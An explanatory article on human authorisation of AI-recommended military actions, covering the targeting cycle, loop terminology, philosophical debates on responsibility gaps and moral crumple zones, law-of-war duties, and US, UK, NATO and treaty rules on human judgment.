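# Human authorisation of consequential actions recommended by AI in military and security decisions

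## What are AI decision-support systems, and what does human authorisation mean?

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give people assessments, predictions or recommended actions, without carrying those actions out. Armed forces can use these systems to help choose what to attack, whom to detain and which plan to follow. These actions are consequential, meaning that they have serious or irreversible effects on people. Officials who defend the use of AI in them usually add that a person makes the final decision. Human authorisation is that final decision, in which someone with the legal power to permit a specific action does so and becomes answerable for it.

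Navigation software is a familiar civilian example of decision support. It proposes a route, and the driver chooses whether to take it (Arthur Holland Michel, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, International Committee of the Red Cross, 2024). Militaries have used computerised aids for decades (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). The older ones follow fixed rules. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check the formula. A system that uses machine learning derives rules from training examples and matches new data against them, so its answers are probabilities, and the user often cannot tell what produced them.

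Systems also differ in how much of the analysis they do for the user. Some describe what they detect, for example by identifying a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Others predict and prescribe. In an ICRC example, the software reports 85% confidence that it has found an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. An officer who receives this fuller message has less to work out, but also less opportunity to notice a mistake in the analysis. This is one reason Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against the word "support", which assumes that the software helps its users, although it sometimes hinders them.

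### Where support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of system by who makes the decision about each particular target. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance what kind of thing it may attack, and the weapon applies that general description to whatever it detects. The user of a decision-support system decides whether to attack a specific building or vehicle. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the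 output and acts on it.

In practice the distinction is less clear. The American Patriot air-defence system uses the same hardware in two modes. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category can depend more on how a force configures and commands a system than on anything inherent in the machine.

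Decision-support products now also do much more than advise. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines an AI-DSS by six functions: taking in data of all kinds, generating insights from it, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that carry out a decision, sharing information, and connecting directly to other military systems. Automating the steps after a decision matters most here. Once a person approves, the US military's Maven Smart System passes target information and fire orders to artillery units. A single product can detect a vehicle, rank it against others, pair it with a weapon and draft the order. Without the approval step, the product and the weapon together would come close to meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon.

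The legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object for this reason to treating such software as a mere aid. They argue that it takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, the functions that first raised concerns about autonomous weapons. The objection has force, but there is still a real difference between requiring a person to act before a weapon is fired and not requiring it, even when the software is identical.

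### The targeting cycle

Armed forces normally follow a procedure called the targeting cycle to get from spotting a possible target to attacking it. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides the cycle into six phases, and American doctrine has a very similar six. The phases overlap and repeat, but in plain terms they run as follows.

The commander first sets objectives and says who may approve what. Staff then look for targets whose loss would serve those objectives, and establish what each candidate is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. The next step is to check each candidate. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), commanders may choose to ask intelligence agencies to vet a target that carries a high risk of mistaken identity or of civilian use, but the agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Validation is more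 formal. In NATO, the commander chairs a board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff, that checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance and international law.

A validated target still needs approval. NATO states explicitly that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it. Planners next match weapons to the target and estimate collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. The commander then approves the target or cancels it. Approval puts the target on the joint prioritised target list, which amounts to a formal order to engage. Units then plan and carry out the strike, and staff assess the result.

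The power to approve an engagement is called target engagement authority. It belongs to a commander, who may delegate it if the rules allow. An analyst who lacks this authority cannot authorise an engagement by clicking "approve". Legal advisers take part from the start, but the commander remains responsible. NATO requires formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially during target development and at the commander's decision.

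The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which deals with known targets and planned strikes. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same general standards of diligence apply, but staff may know the target in less detail before the strike. NATO's procedure does not cover close combat or limit self-defence. The American text has changed since 2018. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions that the service has adopted from an updated version. It also lists new requirements in the service's own targeting doctrine for reducing civilian harm.

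### One invented target, from image to approval

Suppose a satellite photographs a long shed beside a railway siding on the edge of a town. The shed held grain in peacetime, but lorries now arrive there at night, and the attacking force suspects it holds rockets. The table traces this example through the cycle. The human decisions simplify NATO's doctrine, and the software column shows the kind of help described in Blanchard and Bruun and in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

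| Step | What software can do | What a person decides and signs for |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Run wargames that inform the plan | The commander sets the aim, here to cut rocket supply, and says who may approve strikes |
| Finding and developing | Spot the lorries, link them to other reports, place the shed on a ranked list | An analyst accepts the shed as a candidate or drops it |
| Vetting and validation | Gather imagery and reports into one file | Intelligence staff check the file's accuracy; the board accepts the shed, restricts how forces may attack it, or protects it |
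| Legal and collateral-damage review | Map nearby homes, compare munitions, estimate casualties | Trained staff answer for the estimate; the legal adviser gives an opinion |
| Approval | Pair the shed with an aircraft and a bomb, draft the order | The commander judges whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, then approves or cancels |
| Strike | Track activity at the shed, send the approved order | Those carrying out the attack call it off if the shed proves not to be a military objective |
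| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | Staff report the damage, including to civilians; the commander decides whether to strike again |

The difficulty is that the lorries may be collecting grain. NATO tells its forces that if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not. A confidence score does not settle that doubt, because it may be based on how closely the lorries resemble those at known rocket stores, and lorries collecting grain may look much the same. Somebody has to ask what evidence would distinguish the two and whether anyone has it.

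Now suppose that the lorries are about to leave. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways written after the start of the 2026 war in Iran, works through a case of this kind. An analyst asks the system for new options that use only the forces already in position. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the collateral-damage estimate. The analyst, the commander and the military lawyer then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. People make every decision, but the software ranked the target, drew up the options and supplied the casualty figure. *AI Decision Support Systems* concludes that the system has already shaped the choice by the time a person formally authorises force. The case is invented, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the table's right-hand column can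 be complete while most of the thinking has moved to the middle one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI commonly sort human control by the person's position in the "loop" that runs from detection to action.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. In Maven's link to the artillery, for example, the fire order goes out only after approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode is an example if an operator is watching and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. A buried landmine is a clear example, since the soldier who laid it may be a hundred miles away when someone steps on it.

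The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful because they distinguish what happens when the person does nothing. The strike goes ahead if the person is on the loop, but not if they are in it. The labels do not show whether the person understood the decision, had time to consider it or could realistically have refused.

### Presence, veto, approval and judgment

Official assurances tend to run four different things together. Consider an officer at the point where the shed comes up for decision.

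The officer may simply watch the screen, with no power over what follows. If the officer has a veto, the strike goes ahead in ninety seconds unless someone presses stop, so it can proceed because the officer is distracted. If approval is required, the strike waits until the officer approves it, but a tired officer can do that in two seconds without opening the file. Judgment requires the officer to use the evidence to reach their own reasoned view of whether the shed is a military objective and whether the likely harm to the neighbours is excessive, and the officer must be free to say no.

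Approval and judgment do not always occur together. The legal adviser may think harder about the shed than anyone else and still have no power to approve the strike, while the commander, who has that power, may use it without thinking. Human authorisation in the full sense requires the same person to judge the action and approve it, although that person can and should draw on other people's work.

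Holland Michel describes how a system that merges several analyses people used to carry out separately can leave the user to decide only whether to rely on it. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap. To avoid it, the ICRC wants users to have the time and ability to understand an output, challenge it, check it against another source, and disregard it when appropriate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) states that decision support can degrade the judgment on which legal compliance depends, in part through automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants.

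Public assurances mostly concern human approval. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. He added that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Some of that time went on routine work, such as copying figures between spreadsheets, which can be cut without loss. But some went on deliberation, and his statement does not distinguish between the two. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. This assigns responsibility without establishing whether the people who bear it had a fair chance to judge.

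### The two rules

Two rules are meant to keep both approval and judgment with people. Under the rule against machine authorisation, a system may recommend a consequential action, but only a person with the proper authority may permit it. This is meant to avoid a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The rule against oracle treatment requires the person to weigh the recommendation with the other evidence, as one fallible piece of it, rather than treat it as a settled answer.

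The ICRC holds versions of both rules. It says that people must make the legal determinations in war and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a computer program. It also considers that someone who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to meet the obligation to assess all available information. A force can keep either rule while breaking the other. For example, a commander who personally approves every strike because the confidence score is high is authorising each one but still treating the machine as an oracle.

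## Why should a person hold the authority?

The usual argument for keeping consequential decisions with people has three premises:

1. Somebody must be able to answer for a grave harm, such as a killing.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. A person can fairly answer for an action only if they understood it and chose it.

The conclusion is that a person who understands the action must authorise it. Philosophers have defended each premise at length, but the premises show only that some person has to be answerable. That person could be the general who brought the system into service or the engineer who certified it, rather than the officer who approves a particular strike. Much of the disagreement is about whether the need for someone to be answerable means that a person who understands the action must authorise it.

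### Answering for a death

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a war can be just only if someone bears responsibility for the deaths in it. His main reason is respect. Killing enemies when nobody accepts responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. His second, practical reason is that nobody can prosecute a war crime without an identifiable culprit. Sparrow accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal result.

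In *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, a submission to an advisory board of the US Defense Department, Lazar gives two reasons for having someone to blame. People who expect blame take more care, and he thinks that being able to blame wrongdoers also matters in itself, just as even a guilty person deserves a fair trial. Anyone who cares only about the number of deaths will accept only the reason about care, and would accept a machine with nobody to blame if it killed fewer people.

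Improvements in military software do little to weaken the second premise. Sparrow argues that holding something morally responsible means regarding it as a fit object of praise, blame and punishment. Damaging or dismantling a machine would count as punishment only if the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that would leave us owing it something if we had punished the wrong one. A machine could make battlefield decisions far better than any officer and still fail this test. Sparrow adds that a machine that passed would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk.

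The third premise is the basis of the term "responsibility gap", which Matthias introduced in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. This works well enough with ordinary machines, because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the result by using it as directed. For example, the person who lights a candle is to blame if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

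Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the failure, and nobody else had enough control to be fairly blamed. His examples keep learning while in use. If developers instead stop a system from learning before release, they can test it more thoroughly, though its users may still be unable to tell what produced a given output.

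Matthias considers the obvious remedy, which is to have an expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for automated cancer diagnosis because the machine is meant for places that have no senior pathologist. That objection doesn't apply to armed forces, which have officers available. But he also thinks supervision fails when a machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow, and that extra information and speed are two of the main reasons for buying a decision-support system.

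Sparrow applies the problem to war by imagining an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and they cannot control what an independent machine decides. The commander resembles an artillery officer, who is responsible for shells that land off target, but a shell, unlike the aircraft, does not choose where to strike. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot bear full moral responsibility themselves. Blaming the commander anyway would give the victims someone to hold responsible, but it would risk punishing an officer for something beyond the officer's control.

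Sparrow grants that requiring human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he then describes a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe based on an AI's interpretation of radar data. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the icon to make it. Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot is responsible if the icon is wrong, and decision-support systems raise the same question.

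### Tracking and tracing in one strike approval

"Meaningful human control" became a popular phrase in the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for control, and they set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

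Tracking requires the whole arrangement of people and software to respond to the facts and the human reasons that matter morally. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different. The method would have to show children if they were at the target and show none if they were not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave right answers, but for a reason that would fail when a husky was photographed in snow.

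Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to be in a position to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, outlines a scenario that can be used to test both conditions. A commander receives a strike recommendation from an allied country's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours compiling information on activity at the target. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks the legal officer whose standards apply, asks the allied intelligence staff a question, and authorises the strike, which goes well.

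Now suppose that a family had moved into the building that afternoon. The tracking condition depends on whether the recommendation would have changed. If the model scored only vehicles and phone signals, the figure could have stayed at 0.94 with the family inside. Unless the analysts or the commander had another way of finding out, the arrangement fails the condition, even though no family was there. A strike that harms no civilians therefore doesn't prove that it was under human control.

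Tracing depends on who understood the system. The commander knows who will have to answer for the strike, but may not know what 0.94 measures or how often the model has been wrong in similar conditions. The developers may know both but assume commanders will catch the errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a very similar pattern and call it a responsibility gap, because no single person has both the technical understanding and the sense of responsibility.

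The commander can acquire much of this understanding before the ninety seconds begin. A drunk driver answers for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, and a pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. By the same reasoning, a commander who had trained with the model, learned where it fails and set limits on its use could satisfy much of the tracing condition in advance. Designers are obliged to build systems that users can check in this way. However, the commander could not have learned through preparation whether a family had moved in that afternoon.

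Meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, does not guarantee good conduct. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses a system for an unlawful attack has it under such control.

### What the law of war asks of the person who decides

The law of war places three main duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military objectives, enemy fighters and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Precautions in attack include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and customary law binds states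 that have not joined it to the same basic duties.

The treaty places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This assumes someone who is able to comply, though the treaty does not state that a person must approve every strike. Human Rights Watch says that this person needs the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment. It also argues that an armed force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If a force adopts AI to strike faster, and the new pace leaves no time to verify targets, verification was still feasible in the legal sense because the force could have chosen to go more slowly. This argument is persuasive for planned attacks but weaker where the enemy sets the pace, as with incoming missiles.

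Lawyers assess the decision by the standard of the "reasonable commander", asking what a competent commander acting in good faith would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who kills civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake has not necessarily broken the law. What the standard requires is less clear when the information comes from AI. Commanders would find it hard to defend relying on a model they knew confused grain lorries with rocket carriers, and perhaps just as hard to defend ignoring a reliable system's warning that a building was a school. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine has not yet settled what a commander must do when a recommendation comes from AI.

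Proportionality is the duty that software is least able to take over. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce it to numerical computation. In the example of the shed beside the railway, suppose the software correctly predicts that a strike will kill six neighbours and delay rocket deliveries by two days. The commander still has to decide whether six deaths are excessive for a two-day delay. Photographs taken after the strike could not settle that judgement, though they could show that a casualty estimate was wrong.

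A program can assess whether a strike's military advantage justifies the expected civilian deaths only if it has some rate of exchange between the two. If its designers set the rate, they have made the value judgment themselves, before anyone knew the facts of the particular strike. If the program infers the rate from earlier strikes, it copies the judgment of earlier commanders, who may have accepted too much harm. In either case, people still made the judgment, but it is harder to see who they were.

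Dorsey gives an example that predates the current software, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If a strike is expected to kill more civilians than this number, the commander must refer it to a higher authority. The value determines who decides and was never a legal test of how many deaths are acceptable. But a commander whose limit is ten may come to regard nine as unproblematic.

A program's record of accurate predictions is no evidence that it gives civilian lives the right weight, which somebody has to choose and defend. This doesn't prove that commanders weigh lives well. They may disagree widely with one another, and a program would at least be consistent.

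Command responsibility extends liability up the chain of command. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must prevent and report violations by people under their command. They can be liable if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing a violation, and did not do what they feasibly could to stop it. The doctrine is hard to apply to AI because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If an analyst and a commander both relied reasonably and in good faith on a false output, there may be no crime for which a superior could be liable, although the state may still owe reparation if the strike was unlawful.

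Records make it harder for commanders to claim they did not know about a problem. The Cove proposes that units review every strike that began with an AI recommendation and note the model, its confidence score, how staff verified the target and any doubts about the training data. A commander who had read ten such reviews describing the same error could hardly call it a reasonable mistake if it happened again.

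### Is the commander who deploys the system already responsible?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply to Sparrow that the gap he describes does not exist in war. They return to his comparison with child soldiers, using the example of Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, who abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligent, and those who are negligent are responsible for the results. They think the same is true of officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon.

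Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower "blameworthiness gap", which they illustrate with a bridge. Engineers build it to withstand certain loads and weather, and an official inspects it. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, and a stronger bridge would have wasted resources, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller argue that a weapon could create such a gap and still be permissible. In their view, this depends mainly on how the weapon redistributes risk, and an army may not make its own soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger.

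Sparrow had anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that one could hold the commander responsible, but thought it unfair to do so for choices the commander did not control. The disagreement is about whether knowingly accepting a risk makes someone responsible for every resulting harm. We usually say it does when someone fires artillery. We are less sure when a subordinate disobeys orders, and an autonomous weapon has something in common with both cases.

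If Simpson and Müller are right, somebody can be responsible for a strike that no individual approved. The case for human authorisation then has to rest on other grounds, such as the legal duty to weigh the circumstances of each attack or the hope that the person who approves it will notice mistakes.

### Would a more accurate machine be better?

Simpson and Müller also report the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that using robots in war is justified if fewer people die as a result. The argument applies to decision support too. A system might wrongly identify one target in a hundred, while analysts working without it get three in a hundred wrong. An officer who approves everything the system proposes does nothing to reduce its errors, and one who overrules it without good reason makes things worse. Anyone who insists on human authority must either show that people catch some of the system's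 mistakes or accept extra deaths in order to have someone answerable.

Lazar's view allows for accepting somewhat worse results of this kind, since he holds that a process can matter apart from its results. A civilian living near the shed might reasonably object that staying alive matters more than having someone to blame.

Militaries rarely have to choose between a system's help and a commander's authority. A decision-support system can alert staff to civilians they had missed and still leave the decision to the commander, and Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help to protect civilians. The imagined error rates also cover only identification, not whether the harm from striking a correctly identified target would be excessive.

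The case for human authority also doesn't depend on machines being unable to tell soldiers from civilians. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow later concluded provisionally that none of the criticisms he had considered up to that point proved autonomous weapons inherently incapable of making this distinction. He still thought that using them against insurgents, or against infantry in towns, was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

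### Good advice that nobody can explain

The accuracy argument is harder to answer when the best advice looks wrong to the person who must approve it. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* uses an example from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the expert commentators, and the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Later commentary suggested that the move won AlphaGo the game.

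Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to show it. A system might recommend sending a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry on foot, because it has calculated that few enemy infantry are nearby and that the tank's speed will decide the battle. The commander may be unable to see these calculations, and would then have to either reject the recommendation and lose what may be the system's greatest advantage, or order soldiers into apparent danger for reasons nobody at headquarters can state.

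In Simpson's view, the commander has only the system's general record to go on, and establishing that record is mainly the job of the institutions that tested the system and approved it for use. Responsibility therefore moves from the commander to those institutions. A commander who uses the system as directed deserves neither blame for a bad result nor praise for a good one. Simpson extends this to recommendations that look ordinary, since it was never the commander's job to guarantee the system's reliability.

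This is a serious challenge to the third premise, but Simpson's examples make it look stronger than it is. They mostly concern how a commander deploys and risks friendly troops, and his argument rests partly on those troops having consented to danger when they enlisted, which civilians near a target have not done. The duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality also apply to each attack, so certifying that a system is generally reliable cannot establish that a particular building is a military objective or that the harm from attacking it is not excessive. A commander might reasonably accept a surprising manoeuvre because of the system's record, but would need evidence about the target itself before bombing a surprising one.

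An AI system's track record can also mislead, because an army cannot rehearse against its actual enemy and, as Simpson acknowledges, that enemy will adapt. AlphaGo, by contrast, could play the same game against itself repeatedly, with a clear winner each time.

### The moral crumple zone

Simpson also imagines a future version of a ship's defensive gun that must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. The gun fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop, but Simpson doubts that they are responsible for any particular shot. He notes that this arrangement could be useful to a military that wanted an individual to blame, and he calls it exploitative.

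Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator's position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, and the system's reputation survives. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a blog post about Elish's work, lists three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots, and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, and decided that the company was not criminally liable.

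None of these people had the job of approving recommended strikes, so the comparison has limits. The person nearest to a failure may also be at fault, as a safety driver who looks away is. Elish argues that such a person can be blamed out of proportion to the control they had, while the people who designed the job escape attention. The same could easily happen with a strike approval, where the officer's name is on the order but other people chose the model, set the ninety-second limit and decided how much of the evidence would appear on the screen.

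Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that authorisation can preserve responsibility, and not only decide who gets the blame, provided that the tracing condition holds before anything goes wrong. They want someone in the chain to be able and motivated to prevent the harm, and signing an authorisation does not make a person able or motivated to do that. Simpson would look for responsibility mainly among those who authorise and regulate the system. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have rules that ensure deliberate and informed human decisions.

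These answers are largely compatible, because several people can be responsible for one strike. An officer who had the time and evidence to question a recommendation, and could have refused it, shares responsibility with those who supplied the system. If the officer had none of these, blame belongs mainly with whoever created those conditions, even though the officer approved the strike.

The Cove proposes practical ways to put officers in the better position. For strikes above a set level of risk, a second person would also have to approve. The legal officer would ask whether the evidence, without the AI, shows that the target is lawful, and what the commander would want to know given ten more seconds. The article ends with a reminder that commanders can say no.

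## Which rules reserve the decision for people?

No treaty in force expressly requires a person to approve each strike. The closest equivalents are a few policies that governments have written for their own forces and some promises they have made to one another. These documents use similar words, such as "judgment", "control" and "responsibility", but differ in whom they bind and whether they cover software that only makes recommendations.

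The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in 2024. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Many governments want a treaty to secure "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons.

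| Rule | Whom it binds | Main wording on people | Legal force | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Internal policy, which the department can revise or waive | Only as part of a weapon system |
| JSP 936 | British defence staff who develop or use AI | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Internal policy, part compulsory and part recommended | Yes |
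| NATO principles | NATO and its members | "Clear human responsibility" | Political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
| Political Declaration | States that endorse it | Trained users who can make informed judgments | Political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
| Proposed treaty on autonomous weapons | States that would join it | Human control, in wording still under negotiation | None yet | Probably not |

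### What "appropriate" judgment means

Directive 3000.09 requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". A weapon can choose its own targets and still meet this standard, provided that people made informed decisions beforehand about where, when and against what to use it. The directive is therefore not a human-in-the-loop rule, though people often take it for one. American diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, arguing that a missile-defence battery and a bomber need different amounts of human involvement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the phrase lacks a clear definition.

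The directive therefore relies mainly on review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Certain supervised defences against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver of the directive, including the reason and expected duration. This requirement does not give the committees the power to veto a waiver.

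Officers and officials must follow the directive like any other departmental order. But the defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval, and it gives civilians injured in a strike no rights they can enforce in court. It also requires less than the assurance officials gave NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Broader promises from Britain and the allies

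JSP 936 applies more widely, covering British defence staff who develop or use any system that includes AI, whatever its purpose. Its foreword lists decision support as one of the expected benefits because it can make operational planning faster and more rigorous. The UK Ministry of Defence bases the policy on "meaningful human control".

That may be no stricter in practice than the American wording, although it sounds stricter. The ministry's 2022 policy statement, which JSP 936 puts into effect, accepts either real-time supervision or limits that people set on a system in advance. A British commander, like an American one, could therefore comply without approving each target. Limits set in advance could still fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, for instance if a family moved into the building afterwards.

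JSP 936 separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, so some of it is compulsory. But its cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the ministry is still developing many of the tools staff would need to comply. Teams that fall short should understand the risk and plan how to reach the standard. This is candid, and probably realistic for a ministry already running many AI projects, but it makes the compulsory parts less firm than they first appear.

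The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system performs a task, and the same concept can comply or not depending on choices made during its life. This approach suits decision support fairly well, because a program that ranks targets could be harmless in a headquarters that checks every entry and dangerous in one that doesn't. But nobody outside the ministry can tell from the policy whether a particular program complies.

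NATO's principles apply to AI applications in general, so they cover programs that recommend targets. They commit the allies to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The word "human" applies only to responsibility, not to judgment, so an ally could comply by naming an officer who answers for a system, even if that officer seldom examines its recommendations. Another principle, governability, calls for suitable interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

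The Political Declaration comes closer to the rule against treating AI as an oracle. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers all military AI, but it is a statement of good practice with no means of enforcement, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. Like the NATO principles, it doesn't require a person to approve a recommended strike.

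### Rules written for weapons

The broad documents impose few binding requirements. Directive 3000.09, the only document here with a formal approval procedure, concerns weapons. How far it applies to decision-support software depends on whether that software is part of a weapon system.

The directive does cover some programs that find and rank targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks selected targets by priority, as long as the operator chooses which to engage. If a missile launcher's own software picks out the shed beside the railway and displays it to the crew, the directive applies. But a program at headquarters might rank the same shed from the same images, and a commander might then send the coordinates to the same crew. If that program is not part of a weapon system, the directive doesn't govern it. The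 mistake about the grain lorries would be the same in both cases, but the crew would be further from the evidence in the second.

Maven is harder to classify because it both ranks targets and passes approved orders to artillery. A lawyer could argue that it has become part of the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. This makes it unclear which systems a rule about autonomous weapons covers.

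Software outside the directive is not outside the law. Attackers keep their duties under the law of war whatever advice they received, and American targeting doctrine, which the military revised in April 2026, governs how staff approve a target. The Defense Department's own ethical principles of 2020 apply to all its AI. Additional Protocol I also requires its members to check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful, although lawyers disagree about whether a recommendation program counts as one. (The EU's AI Act doesn't help, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.)

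The directive normally requires senior officials to confirm that a new autonomous weapon works as intended in realistic conditions. It doesn't require the same review for a headquarters program that proposes a hundred targets a day, on the theory that a person will check each proposal. That may be true in a given headquarters, but the directive doesn't assign anyone to verify it.

### The talks in Geneva

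States that want firmer rules have pursued them mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. More than 120 states belong to it. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. Since 2023 its task has been to draft elements of an "instrument" whose form is still open. It could be a binding protocol, like the one that bans blinding lasers, or voluntary guidelines.

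The convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, continued the work on an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate binding rules. The members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a stronger mandate. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations on autonomous weapons and three voted against, but a majority of that size cannot override objections under the convention.

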